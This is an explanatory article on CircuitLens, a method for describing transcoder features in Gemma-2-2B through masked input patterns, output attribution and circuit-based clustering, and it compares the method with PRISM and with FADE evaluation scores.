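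So much text is removed because explainer models do badly with full texts and highlighted activations. Golimblevskaia and colleagues complain of generic results such as "variety of words on variety of topics", and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that more context can make explanations vaguer. A less drastic option is to make sure the source token is visible and keep the text around it. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) does this for signals that make a head attend from one token to another. Each of its examples is a 32-token span containing both tokens. The extra text gives the explainer model more information but can also distract it.

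Masking relies on a source token's text to indicate what the head took from it. In the "Amanda" example, the head passed on information about the whole name, so if the pattern kept only "anda", the explainer model would have to infer the rest. CircuitLens computes which earlier features contributed, but it uses them to group the inputs and doesn't print them in the pattern.

The pattern may also omit the words that directed a head's attention, because the shares treat attention as fixed. Luger and colleagues described a rhyming head in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online interpretability journal. The head attends from the second token of "gleam" to the newline after "dream". A pattern based on its shares would keep the newline and could mask "dream", even though that word explains why the head attended to the newline.

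The same thing would probably happen with the "board" feature, whose pattern for "blackboard: shared black" would be roughly "board [...] black". Other texts might give "board [...] chalk" or "board [...] key". The explainer model would identify "board" immediately, which is clearly better than seeing only "black", "chalk" and "key". But the pattern would omit the first "black", which is the evidence that the feature depends on repetition.

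### Feature L12F619

Golimblevskaia and colleagues' main example is L12F619, feature 619 in the layer 12 transcoder of Google's Gemma-2-2B. Layer 12 is a hard test because only about six of its features are active on a typical token, most respond to very specific patterns of context, and few fire reliably on a particular token.

The words that activate L12F619 look unrelated. Golimblevskaia and colleagues sorted the texts into groups and saw some common ground within each group, but they found a general rule only when they looked at the kept source tokens. Each activating word refers to something the text has already mentioned or marks with a word such as "the", "this", "that", "former" or "latter". In an invented example, the rule would be hard to guess from "proposal", "river" and "group" alone, but fairly obvious from "this proposal", "that river" and "the latter group".

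This reading explains the activating words much better than a list of topics would, but it is less secure than the reading of the "board" feature, because "the" comes before so many nouns that it would turn up in almost any set of English sentences. The head attributions give it some support. They indicate that information from these words raised the feature, although the z-score cut doesn't show by how much. The procedure also looks only at texts on which the feature fires, so it can't show how many nouns after "the" leave L12F619 inactive. With a word this common, there could be a great many. Finding out would require a rule like the one for "board", checked in both directions on ordinary text.

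In image models, too, where a feature is active can differ from what drives it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) attributes each feature's activation to the input image and finds that the resulting explanations often differ from those suggested by where the feature is active. The paper proposes extending the method to language models, which mix context between positions in much the same way.

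### What the feature helps the model write

Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by their causes. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but the inputs that drive it have no simple description. They argue that describing what drives a feature may require approximating all the computation that leads up to it, while its effect on the output may still be simple.

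CircuitLens can therefore add output tokens to the pattern. Starting from the token where the feature is most active, the model generates 15 new tokens, and CircuitLens checks whether the feature contributed to each one. The model chooses a token by computing a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The logit of token $y$ is the dot product of the final residual stream with a vector $u_y$ (again leaving out some constants), so the feature's contribution to it is

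$$a_i\,(d_i\cdot J\cdot u_y)$$

where $a_i$ and $d_i$ are the feature's activation and decoder vector, and $J$ is the Jacobian from the point where the feature writes to the final residual stream, with everything nonlinear fixed as before.

A positive contribution doesn't necessarily make the token more likely. If the feature raised every logit by the same amount, the probabilities wouldn't change. The formula includes only the feature's effect on the generated token's logit, so a researcher would have to compare that with its effect on the other tokens' logits to know whether the feature made the token more likely.

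Feature L21F91 shows how a feature's effect on the output can add to what its input tokens suggest. It mainly promotes phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on", although the tokens it fires on, "on" and certain verbs, suggest a feature for a preposition or some grammatical position. In one text, it fires at the end of "shall be conducted on", and the model continues with "the basis of the results", so the resulting pattern is "work [...] conducted on the basis". In another, it fires on "proposed" at the end of a sentence about a new tunnelling mechanism, and the model begins the next sentence with "The mechanism is based on".

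A method that checked only the next token would miss the second case, but such cases are uncommon. In deeper layers, most of the influence still falls on the first generated token. Features in early layers rarely contribute directly to the output, and for layer 0, checking the later tokens adds only about 1.4% of samples. Much of the influence that early features have on what the model writes probably passes through later features, and the direct contribution doesn't include it.

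Golimblevskaia and colleagues also show patterns with both input and output sides for a feature that fires on colour words. "A girl in a knee-length white dress" becomes "knee-length white dress", with "white" as the activating token. Heads can't attend to later tokens, so only "knee-length" can be a source here, and "dress" must come from the output side. A phrase about a little grey mouse is reduced to "grey".

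For this feature, the extra work makes little difference. In the CircuitLens description, the feature fires on colour adjectives, often describing clothing, and on adjectives for materials. An existing description on Neuronpedia, a public database of features, is "words describing colors or materials". Similar descriptions are likely when the activating token is itself the main clue.

### Instructions to the explainer model

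The explainer model, GPT-4o-mini, receives one group of patterns at a time, with instructions to treat the fragments as the only evidence and not to imagine any surrounding text. It must first treat the patterns as raw strings and count repeated words, letters, punctuation and word endings before considering their meaning. The instructions also point it to capital letters, token positions, and function words such as articles and pronouns. It may generalise to a concept only after these steps.

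If one token or structure dominates, the explainer model must answer with that token or structure. Otherwise it writes a sentence of fewer than 20 words, or "No concept found" if nothing recurs. The prompt includes an example that describes fragments such as "important to", "helps to" and "allows us to" as uses of "to" in phrases about purpose or enabling an action. A second prompt then merges the descriptions of all the groups into one sentence of fewer than 30 words.

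These rules suit L12F619, whose kept tokens are mostly small words that an explainer model looking for a topic would ignore. They work less well when the source tokens share a meaning but not a spelling. For example, if many different first names drive a feature, the literal search will find almost no repeated words to count. The rules may also lead the explainer model to report a common word that recurs by chance. Because the prompt forbids assumptions about the missing text, the explainer model can't be expected to identify a cause that the masking removed.

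The new instructions are introduced together with the masking, so either could be the source of an improvement in the descriptions. Separating their effects would require giving the same instructions to an explainer model that sees the full sentences.

### Computing cost

Golimblevskaia and colleagues spend about 5 GPU-hours caching the activations and about 8 more on the input analysis for every 1,000 features. The input analysis takes roughly 29 seconds per feature, or 0.3 seconds per sampled text. Analyzing a transcoder with 16,000 features for one layer of Gemma-2-2B would take about 130 GPU-hours.

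For a million features, the input analysis would take around 8,000 GPU-hours. Paulo and colleagues estimated that their simpler pipeline could describe as many features for $200. The output analysis takes even more compute, since every generated token needs a forward and a backward pass through the model. Generating 15 tokens for each of 100 texts takes 1,500 forward and 1,500 backward passes per feature. Golimblevskaia and colleagues therefore don't study output patterns on their own. They say these patterns often reveal little without the input patterns that triggered the feature.

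## How are activating inputs sorted into clusters?

A feature can fire for several unrelated reasons. If the explainer model were given all 100 sampled patterns at once, it would have to cover them with a single description, which would probably be vague. CircuitLens therefore sorts the texts into groups first, a step Golimblevskaia and colleagues call circuit-based clustering. Two texts go into the same group if many of the same parts of the model helped activate the feature on both, whatever the texts are about. The researchers argue that grouping texts by meaning isn't enough because it ignores the mechanism behind each activation.

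### Contribution sets

For each text, CircuitLens lists the components that contributed significantly to the activation. This list is the text's contribution set, and it has two kinds of element:

- An upstream transcoder feature, identified by its layer and number.
- An attention head, identified by its layer, its number and the distance in tokens from the source token to the activating token.

Suppose a feature fires on "proposal" in "this proposal", and head 4 of layer 9 brings information from "this". The set then contains the triple (9, 4, 1), which gives the layer, head and distance. A head that brings information from two source tokens appears in two triples, one for each distance.

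Head attribution supplies only the triples, and the upstream features alone can determine the clusters. Two texts that depend on the same heads may therefore fall into different clusters, and the existence of a cluster is not evidence that any particular head matters. Golimblevskaia and colleagues explain why texts belong to the same cluster by pointing to the cluster's upstream features.

A contribution set records only whether each component contributed significantly, not the size of its share, so a head that supplied 60% of the activation counts the same as one that barely qualified. Because upstream features and heads overlap, the same information may also count twice.

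The next step removes rare elements. If $S_j$ is the contribution set of text $j$ and there are $N$ texts, an element $f$ stays only if

$$\frac{|\{j:f\in S_j\}|}{N}\ge\rho$$

This filter is meant to discard components that matter only for isolated texts, and it makes clustering faster. Golimblevskaia and colleagues don't give a value for $\rho$. The choice matters because a rare meaning can produce the same low counts as noise. With 100 texts and $\rho=0.1$, the filter would remove every element specific to a group of fewer than ten texts.

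CircuitLens then compares every pair of sets by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of elements they share divided by the number of different elements they contain between them. One minus the similarity gives a distance:

$$d(A,B)=1-\frac{|S_A\cap S_B|}{|S_A\cup S_B|}$$

Identical sets have a distance of 0, and sets with nothing in common have a distance of 1.

### The clustering algorithm

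The last step looks for regions where many texts lie close together. *Circuit Insights* names DBSCAN as the algorithm in the main text but HDBSCAN in the appendix, which gives the settings `eps` = 0.7 and `min_samples` = 3. DBSCAN needs both settings, whereas HDBSCAN searches over a range of distances and doesn't require a fixed `eps`, although some versions accept one. DBSCAN is therefore the more natural reading, but the paper doesn't settle which was used.

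With these settings, DBSCAN works as follows:

1. A text is a core point if at least three texts, including itself, lie within a distance of 0.7.
2. Core points within 0.7 of each other belong to the same cluster.
3. Any other text within 0.7 of a core point joins that point's cluster.
4. The remaining texts are outliers.

The researcher doesn't have to choose the number of clusters in advance, and a text that resembles no others doesn't have to go anywhere.

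Take four texts with the contribution sets {a, b, c}, {a, b, d}, {a, c, e} and {a, f, g}. The first two share two elements out of four, so their distance is 0.5. The full list of distances is:

| | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Text 2 | | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Text 3 | | | 0.8 |

At 0.7, texts 2 and 3 are both close enough to text 1 to make it a core point. They join its cluster, and text 4 is an outlier. But texts 2 and 3 are as far from each other as either is from text 4. They are in the same cluster only because text 1 links them. In a larger sample, a chain of such links can join texts that have nothing in common.

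At 0.8, all four texts are neighbours of one another, so they form one cluster, even though text 4 shares only "a" with the rest.

The frequency filter can have the same effect as raising the distance. If $\rho$ is 0.5, an element must appear in at least two of the four texts. This removes "f" and "g", the elements that made text 4 different, and leaves {a, b, c}, {a, b}, {a, c} and {a}. Text 4 is now only 0.5 from texts 2 and 3, so it joins the cluster even at 0.7. A value of 0.5 is probably much higher than anyone would use with 100 texts, but a lower value would still remove the elements that distinguish small groups.

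### When the same head reads from different distances

Because each triple includes a distance, the same head counts as a different element when its source token is at a different distance. Suppose a feature fires on "proposal" in both "this proposal" and "this new proposal", with the same two upstream features and the same head reading from "this". The head's source is one token away in the first text and two tokens away in the second. The two sets therefore share only the upstream features, which are two of the four distinct elements, so the distance between the sets is 0.5. Without the token distances in the triples, the sets would be identical.

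A distance of 0.5 is small enough for the texts to be neighbours. But if three heads read from "this" and the texts share only one upstream feature, the sets have one element in common out of seven, so their distance is 0.86, which is too large even at the looser setting of 0.8. The texts could then end up in separate clusters just because one of them contains an adjective.

The frequency filter adds a second problem for features that depend on distant words. A transcoder feature that worked like the "board" feature could have its source token almost anywhere earlier in the sentence. If the distances were spread evenly over 20 values in 100 texts, each triple would appear in only five texts. With $\rho=0.1$, the filter would remove all 20 triples, even though the head contributed in all 100 texts. The head that explains the feature would then have no influence on the clusters. The source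 tokens could still appear in the input patterns, since the filter applies only to the clustering.

Including the distance makes sense for some features because it separates texts where the source is the word immediately before from texts where it is earlier, which can be a grammatical difference. Using a few broad ranges instead of exact distances, such as one token, two to four tokens and more than four, would preserve most of that information and create fewer rare elements.

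### How many clusters a feature has

Golimblevskaia and colleagues counted the clusters per feature in four layers of Gemma-2-2B. The average was 1.05 in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21.

The figure for layer 0 is low partly because of the method: a layer 0 feature has no earlier transcoder features, so its contribution sets can contain only layer 0's own heads. Golimblevskaia and colleagues add that layer 0 features mostly respond to particular tokens regardless of context, which leaves little for the clustering to find.

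Features with a single cluster are rarer in layer 7 than in the other three layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues take this as clear evidence of polysemanticity, but the number of clusters depends on the settings as well as on the features. They use the same distance for all layers, although the number of components that could enter a set grows with depth. The number of active upstream features also varies greatly. On a typical token, about 76 features are active in the layer 0 transcoder and 70 in layer 7, compared with 6 in layer 12 and 13 in layer 21. Larger sets can differ in more ways, so set size may partly explain why cluster counts differ between layers.

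The number of clusters per feature varies widely around the average in layer 12, where many features have one cluster and others have many. This layer also has the largest share of features whose texts are all outliers, meaning that DBSCAN found no text with at least two others within 0.7. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of separating activations that depend on circuits from those that depend on meaning. Varying source distances could produce the same result in a layer so dependent on context. Extreme cases are less common in layer 21. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that features this close to the output take part in several circuits to support particular continuations.

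### Several meanings or several routes to one meaning

Sorting inputs by mechanism began with work on image models. Dreyer (2024), in *PURE*, took the images that most strongly activated a neuron, calculated how much each lower-level neuron contributed, and grouped the images by these contributions. The method could then assign a new image to the nearest group. It assumes that each meaning of a polysemantic neuron has its own circuit. But a model could have several circuits for the same meaning, in which case the clusters would overstate how polysemantic the feature is.

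L21F612, a Gemma feature that often fires in medical text, comes closest to what Dreyer's assumption predicts. Its activating texts form three clusters with noticeably different upstream features:

- In the first cluster, the upstream features respond to arms and other body parts, to diseases of joints and bones, and to medical procedures on animals. There is also one for the word "our". The feature's effect on the output fits this context, since it helps the model produce names of body parts. After "flexion in", for example, the model writes "knee", even if the text hasn't mentioned a body part yet.
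- In the second cluster, the upstream features respond to dashes, to tokens that follow a dash, and to expressions such as "by-the-book".
- In the third cluster, many upstream features are again medical, while others respond to abbreviations or to "@" and "at".

The dash cluster seems to have a separate cause. The other two are harder to tell apart because both depend on medical features. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suspect that the general medical context drives the third cluster more than any particular word does. If they are right, the first and third clusters may be two versions of the same response. The interpretation of each cluster also depends on the descriptions of its upstream features, which may be wrong.

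The colour feature from the previous section has one meaning, but at a distance of 0.7 its texts split into white clothes, such as a dress and a lab coat, and green or black containers, such as a plastic bag and a box. White flowers, a grey mouse and a blue frock are outliers. At 0.8, the texts form a single cluster of colour and material adjectives, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues think is easier to interpret. They report that the 0.7 setting often splits features with one meaning in this way, and they call the smaller groups sub-circuits of the main circuit.

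The outliers can also affect the final description. It mentions "white", "green" and "black", which are the colours in the two smaller clusters, but not blue or grey. L12F619 also has three clusters that follow a single rule.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues say that all the colour feature's texts share circuits with 13 upstream features: one for materials, nine for colours and three that appear almost everywhere. Each text's contribution set probably contains only some of the 13. The upstream features for "white" and "black" may differ, for instance, even though both contribute to the same colour feature. If every set contained all 13, the split at 0.7 would be surprising, because two sets that share 13 elements are more than 0.7 apart only if they have at least 31 unshared elements between them, and contribution sets are supposed to be short.

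A cluster is thus better evidence of a distinct route than of a distinct meaning. To tell whether clusters differ in meaning, a researcher has to compare their descriptions or check whether they merge when the distance increases slightly. Merging the descriptions into one sentence fixes cases like the colour feature, but it can also make a polysemantic feature seem coherent. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that future work could choose the clustering settings by how well the resulting descriptions score.

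### Upstream features that are nearly always present

Three features, L6F2267, L7F3099 and L8F3099, contribute on most texts for both L21F612 and the colour feature. They are dense (they fire on a large share of all text), and Golimblevskaia and colleagues found their activations hard to interpret. One possible explanation is that they help the transcoders reduce reconstruction error while keeping most other features inactive.

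Dense features make all contribution sets look more alike. Suppose two texts share only these three features, and each set also has $k$ elements of its own. Their distance is

$$d=\frac{2k}{2k+3}$$

For $k=3$ this is 0.67, so the texts are neighbours at a setting of 0.7 although they have nothing specific in common. At 0.8, they are still neighbours with up to six elements each of their own. The element "a" in the four-text example had the same effect. This weakens the case for the looser setting, because a single large cluster can result from a shared meaning or just shared background activity. The upstream colour features suggest a shared meaning for the colour feature, but a researcher would have to check this for other features.

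The frequency filter removes only rare elements, so it leaves the dense features in. Adding an upper limit would remove them, but it could also remove the upstream colour features, which are the best evidence that the colour feature has a single meaning. A better test might be how often an upstream feature contributes to other features. A dense feature would contribute to many unrelated features, while a colour feature would contribute mostly to features related to colour.

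### Grouping by meaning instead

The main alternative is to group activating texts by what they say, as Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues do in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025). PRISM doesn't use transcoders or attributions, so it works for neurons as well as for learned features. It has three steps:

1. It collects 1,000 excerpts of 512 tokens from the top 1% of the feature's activations, measured by the average over each excerpt.
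2. A separate language model turns each excerpt into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and an algorithm called k-means divides the embeddings into five groups.
3. The explainer model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, receives the 20 most strongly activating excerpts in each group and writes a description for the group.

K-means always produces a preset number of groups and assigns every excerpt to one of them, so PRISM gets five groups even for a feature with one meaning. PRISM therefore compares the five groups' descriptions. If they are similar, the feature probably has one meaning, and if they differ, it is probably polysemantic. One SAE feature in Gemma got five descriptions that all referred to time in different contexts. One GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic got descriptions as different as quantities and indefinite articles.

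In a small study of eight features, seven people wrote descriptions for the groups and rated how similar they were. Their ratings generally agreed with PRISM's. For one polysemantic neuron, their average was 0.40 and PRISM's score was 0.38, on a scale where 1 means a single meaning. The participants saw groups that PRISM had already made, so the study tested PRISM's labels and similarity measure but not whether the grouping was right.

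Kopf and colleagues also varied the number of groups for 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They had a language model write texts to match each description and measured how often these texts activated the neuron more strongly than random texts did. A useless description would score about 0.5.

| Number of groups | Best description | Average description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
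| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

As the number of groups increases, the best description scores higher but the average score falls. The best score rises partly because the best of ten attempts usually beats a single attempt. The falling average suggests that the extra groups often aren't separate meanings, since a correct description of any one of a neuron's meanings should still score well against random text. Kopf and colleagues attribute the fall to the extra groups breaking up coherent patterns.

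OpenAI's original descriptions of these neurons scored 0.64. PRISM reached 0.75 with only one group, so much of its advantage seems to come from something other than clustering. It did far worse on SAE features in Gemma, where its best descriptions averaged 0.54 and its average description scored 0.43. These low scores matter when comparing PRISM with CircuitLens, which also works on sparse features. Golimblevskaia and colleagues cite PRISM but don't include it in their comparisons, so their argument against grouping by meaning is untested.

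*NeuronScope* (2026) writes descriptions before forming groups. One language-model agent proposes broad explanations from strongly activating texts, a second breaks them into simple parts, and a third groups the parts by meaning. A fourth agent then revises each description according to how the neuron responds.

### What each kind of grouping misses

An embedding of a 512-token excerpt mostly reflects the topic of the whole excerpt, which may have little to do with why a feature fired. L12F619 fires in texts on all kinds of topics, and grouping them by meaning would probably give one cluster about politics, one about geography and so on. The word "this" or "the" before the activating word would barely change the embedding. But grouping by meaning would probably put a white dress and a blue frock together, while the circuit-based method at 0.7 puts the dress in a cluster and leaves the frock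 out.

The circuit-based method can miss differences between texts too. It compares only named components, so the contribution sets omit anything the transcoders fail to reproduce. Texts with different meanings could also look alike if they use the same heads and general upstream features, and the upstream features that distinguish them fall just below the cutoff for a significant contribution.

Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, provide direct evidence that the two kinds of grouping differ. They studied a model's different continuations of one prompt rather than the inputs that activate one feature, but they compared the same two kinds of information. For each continuation, they calculated an embedding of its meaning and a list of how much each transcoder feature in the prompt contributed to its words. They then clustered the continuations by one kind of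 information, using k-means, and checked how well the clusters fitted the other. Clusters that were clearly separate in meaning could be badly mixed in mechanism, and vice versa. In one example, two answers meant nearly the same but had different contributing features, while a third answer with a different meaning had nearly the same contributing features as one of them.

Their lists contain no attention heads but include the size and sign of every contribution, which CircuitLens discards. In these lists, each upstream feature is also identified by its exact position, which is possible because every continuation starts from the same prompt. CircuitLens compares different sentences, in which words at the same position are unrelated.

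Cho and colleagues' own method uses both kinds of information at once. It chooses the clusters that minimise

$$H+\beta\big(\gamma D_{\text{meaning}}+(1-\gamma)D_{\text{mechanism}}\big)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the cluster sizes, which is low when there are few clusters, and each $D$ measures how much the members of a cluster differ from its centre. The setting $\gamma$ determines how much meaning counts relative to mechanism, and $\beta$ determines how fine the clusters are. They tested the method on 300 ambiguous questions with 500 answers each from the model Qwen3-8B. In 94% of the settings, it had a lower combined $D$ than k-means on either kind of information alone. This is partly what one would expect, since their method minimises that quantity and k-means doesn't. Stronger support comes from their steering experiments, in which changing the model's activity along a direction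 taken from a cluster affected how likely the answers in that cluster were.

They also gradually increased $\beta$ for a question about who sang a particular song. As they did, the broad clusters split into finer ones that kept many of the same leading upstream features, so the result resembled a family tree. HDBSCAN builds a similar tree and then selects clusters from it. For the colour feature, such a tree could show white clothes and green or black containers as two branches of one group, so a researcher wouldn't have to choose between 0.7 and 0.8.

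## Do these explanations describe features better?

CircuitLens produces clearly better descriptions than older methods when it uses the strongest activations from 2.3 billion tokens of text. When it uses activations of all strengths from 24 million tokens, its descriptions are mostly no better, and worse by some measures. Golimblevskaia and colleagues report both results for ten layers of Gemma-2-2B, using scores from FADE, a set of four automatic measures that assess different qualities.

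### How FADE scores a description

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) defines four measures: clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness. Each uses a language model as a judge. In the paper's experiments, the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which also writes the CircuitLens descriptions. A text's activation here means the feature's highest activation on any token in the text.

Clarity measures whether the description is precise enough for the judge to write new texts that activate the feature. FADE compares these texts with ordinary ones. Let $P$ be the probability that a random written text has a higher activation than a random ordinary text, counting a tie as half. Then

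$$\text{clarity}=|2P-1|$$

The published formula doesn't mention ties, but each tie has to count as half a win. Most texts don't activate a sparse feature at all, so if ties counted as losses, a description whose texts never activated the feature would get a clarity of 1. If ordinary text never activates a feature and 60% of the written texts do, $P$ is 0.8 and clarity is 0.6. For a sparse feature, clarity is therefore roughly the share of written texts that activate it.

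Responsiveness and purity use real text instead. FADE selects 500 texts, 50 with the strongest activations and the rest from fixed percentile ranges. The judge rates each text 0 if the described concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present, and FADE discards the texts rated 1. Responsiveness applies the clarity formula to the texts rated 2 and the texts rated 0.

Purity is the average precision of the same ratings. FADE ranks the texts by activation, calculates at each text that contains the concept what share of the texts so far contain it, and averages these shares. If only the first and third texts contain the concept, purity is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. A feature with a second meaning that the description leaves out will score lower, because texts with that meaning will also rank near the top.

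Faithfulness measures the feature's effect on what the model writes. FADE sets the feature's activation to various multiples of its maximum, from −50 to 50, and has the model continue 50 texts by 30 tokens each. The judge then rates whether the concept appears in each continuation. If $R_0$ is the share of continuations with the concept when the feature is set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any setting, then

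$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0}$$

The measures penalise different mistakes. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semantic Regexes* that a description that is too broad lowers clarity, while one that is too narrow lowers responsiveness and purity. Puri and colleagues give the example of a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" whose description was "belt". Clarity was low because most texts that the judge would write about belts don't activate the feature. Responsiveness and purity were high, probably because FADE selects many texts by their activation, so the sampled texts with "belt" mostly contained the full expression.

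### What the judge can get wrong

Puri and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's ratings with those of the larger GPT-4o. The smaller model agreed on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated 0 (concept absent) and 79% of those it rated 2 (clearly present), but only 45% of those it rated 1. The disagreement on texts rated 0 still matters, because they outnumbered texts rated 2 by 12 to 1. GPT-4o-mini gave a higher rating to about 16,000 of them, while both models gave a 2 to only about 15,600 texts. FADE discards any of the 16,000 that GPT-4o-mini rated 1, but it treats the rest as containing the concept.

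FADE also assumes that a concept is rare in ordinary text. L12F619, the feature that responds to things already mentioned or marked with words like "the" and "this", probably violates this. A judge could find such a reference in almost any sentence, including many where the feature doesn't fire, so a correct description would get a low responsiveness score. Its purity would be hard to interpret, since even a random ranking gets a purity roughly equal to the share of texts that contain the concept.

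The judge rates whole texts, so a description can score well without identifying the token the feature fires on. Paulo and colleagues tested a similar whole-text score against human ratings of 81 descriptions and found a rank correlation of 0.59. The correlation was 0.69 for a score that also required the judge to check the marked tokens. These automatic scores are therefore useful for comparing averages over many features, but less useful for deciding whether one description is right.

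### The baselines

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compare CircuitLens with Neuronpedia's existing descriptions and with a method called MaxAct\*. They couldn't find a detailed account of how Neuronpedia's descriptions were made, but the general approach follows OpenAI's original method for describing neurons.

MaxAct\* comes from the FADE paper. It finds the 1,000 texts with the highest activations in the 2.3-billion-token dataset, picks 15 of them at random and marks the activating tokens in each. On features from a Gemma-2-2B SAE, MaxAct\* had a clarity of 0.57, compared with 0.43 for Neuronpedia. Golimblevskaia, Jain and Puri were joint first authors of the FADE paper, so largely the same researchers designed the measures, the stronger baseline and CircuitLens.

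MaxAct\* prompts the explainer model to focus on the marked tokens and ignore the rest of the sentence unless absolutely necessary. This is reasonable for features that respond to a particular word, but it puts MaxAct\* at a disadvantage on features whose cause is elsewhere in the sentence. A fairer test of CircuitLens on such features would include a baseline that prompts the explainer model to look for earlier words that might matter.

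### Scores on Gemma-2-2B

The table gives the average scores in each layer. The CircuitLens columns use only input patterns, without the tokens that the feature helped the model write.

| Measure | Layer | Neuronpedia | MaxAct\* | CircuitLens, 24 million tokens | CircuitLens, 2.3 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| | 4 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
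| | 7 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| | 10 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| | 12 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| | 15 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| | 18 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| | 21 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| | 23 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| | 25 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| | Mean | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Responsiveness | 0 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| | 4 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
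| | 7 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| | 10 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| | 12 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| | 15 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| | 18 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| | 21 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| | 23 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| | 25 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| | Mean | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Purity | 0 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| | 4 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
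| | 7 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| | 10 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| | 12 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| | 15 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| | 18 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| | 21 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| | 23 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| | 25 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| | Mean | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

With the large dataset, CircuitLens has higher clarity than MaxAct\* in all ten layers, by 0.07 to 0.31. It also has higher responsiveness up to layer 15. From layer 18 on, the two methods are about equal in responsiveness, and CircuitLens has slightly lower purity. With the small dataset, CircuitLens has higher clarity in only four layers, and lower responsiveness and purity in all ten.

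The improvement in layer 0 clarity from 0.49 to 0.80 is surprising because features there mostly respond to particular tokens, so they should gain little from source tokens or clustering. A more likely cause is that CircuitLens hides most of the sentence and tells the explainer model to name a dominant token exactly, which would stop the model from describing a topic instead. In layer 12, where context matters most, clarity rises from 0.17 to 0.27. That is a large relative improvement, but most texts written from these descriptions still fail to activate the feature.

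Adding output tokens to the patterns makes little difference. Average clarity rises from 0.40 to 0.43 with the small dataset and from 0.60 to 0.62 with the large one. The largest gain is in layer 21 with the small dataset, from 0.41 to 0.52.

Faithfulness is about 0.02 to 0.06 for every method in nearly every layer. With 50 continuations, one extra text that mentions the concept raises the score by 0.02. FADE also takes the best of several settings and never gives a negative score, so chance alone could produce an average above zero.

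Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute these low scores to redundancy, because changing one transcoder feature has little effect when other parts of the model do similar work. They contrast transcoders, which write only one MLP layer's contribution to the residual stream, with SAEs that decompose the whole stream. Puri and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, average faithfulness was about 0.17 for SAE features and 0.01 for neurons. Researchers could test the explanation directly by changing groups of related features together, as Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest.

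### What the comparison can't separate

The two CircuitLens runs differ in both the amount of text and the sampling method. The small run (24 million tokens) samples activations of all strengths, while the large run (2.3 billion tokens) samples only the strongest. Golimblevskaia and colleagues conclude that CircuitLens still depends on the dataset, but the scores don't show how much of the difference is due to the dataset's size. Measuring that would require using the same sampling method on both datasets. They also don't report MaxAct\* scores for the small dataset, so it isn't clear that CircuitLens handles limited text better than MaxAct\*.

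FADE probably favours top sampling. If a feature fires on 1% of texts, FADE draws about 112 texts from the top 5%, of which about 22 would activate the feature, and adds the 50 strongest. More than two thirds of the activating texts in the test would then be among the strongest in the dataset, and top sampling gives the explainer model the same kind of text.

A different test can reverse the result. Paulo and colleagues scored descriptions on ten texts from each tenth of the activation range, and descriptions based only on top examples did worse on average than those based on the whole range. Golimblevskaia and colleagues say whole-range sampling gives a truer picture of how a feature generally behaves. Their FADE scores don't support this, but the FADE test includes so few weak activations that it could easily miss the benefit.

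No reported variant separates masking from clustering either. A researcher could test them separately by giving the explainer model masked texts without clustering them, and clustered texts without masking them. A third variant could combine the new instructions with full sentences. A difference in the number of examples is unlikely to explain the gap, since Puri and colleagues found that raising the number from 15 to 50 improved the clarity of SAE descriptions only from 0.57 to 0.60.

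### WeightLens

Golimblevskaia and colleagues also introduce WeightLens, which describes a feature by the tokens that activate it on their own. It needs neither an explainer model nor a text dataset. It works through the transcoders from the first layer to the last, in three steps:

1. It multiplies the feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary and keeps the outliers as candidates. The cut-off is a z-score of 4 for GPT-2 and 4.5 for Gemma and Llama.
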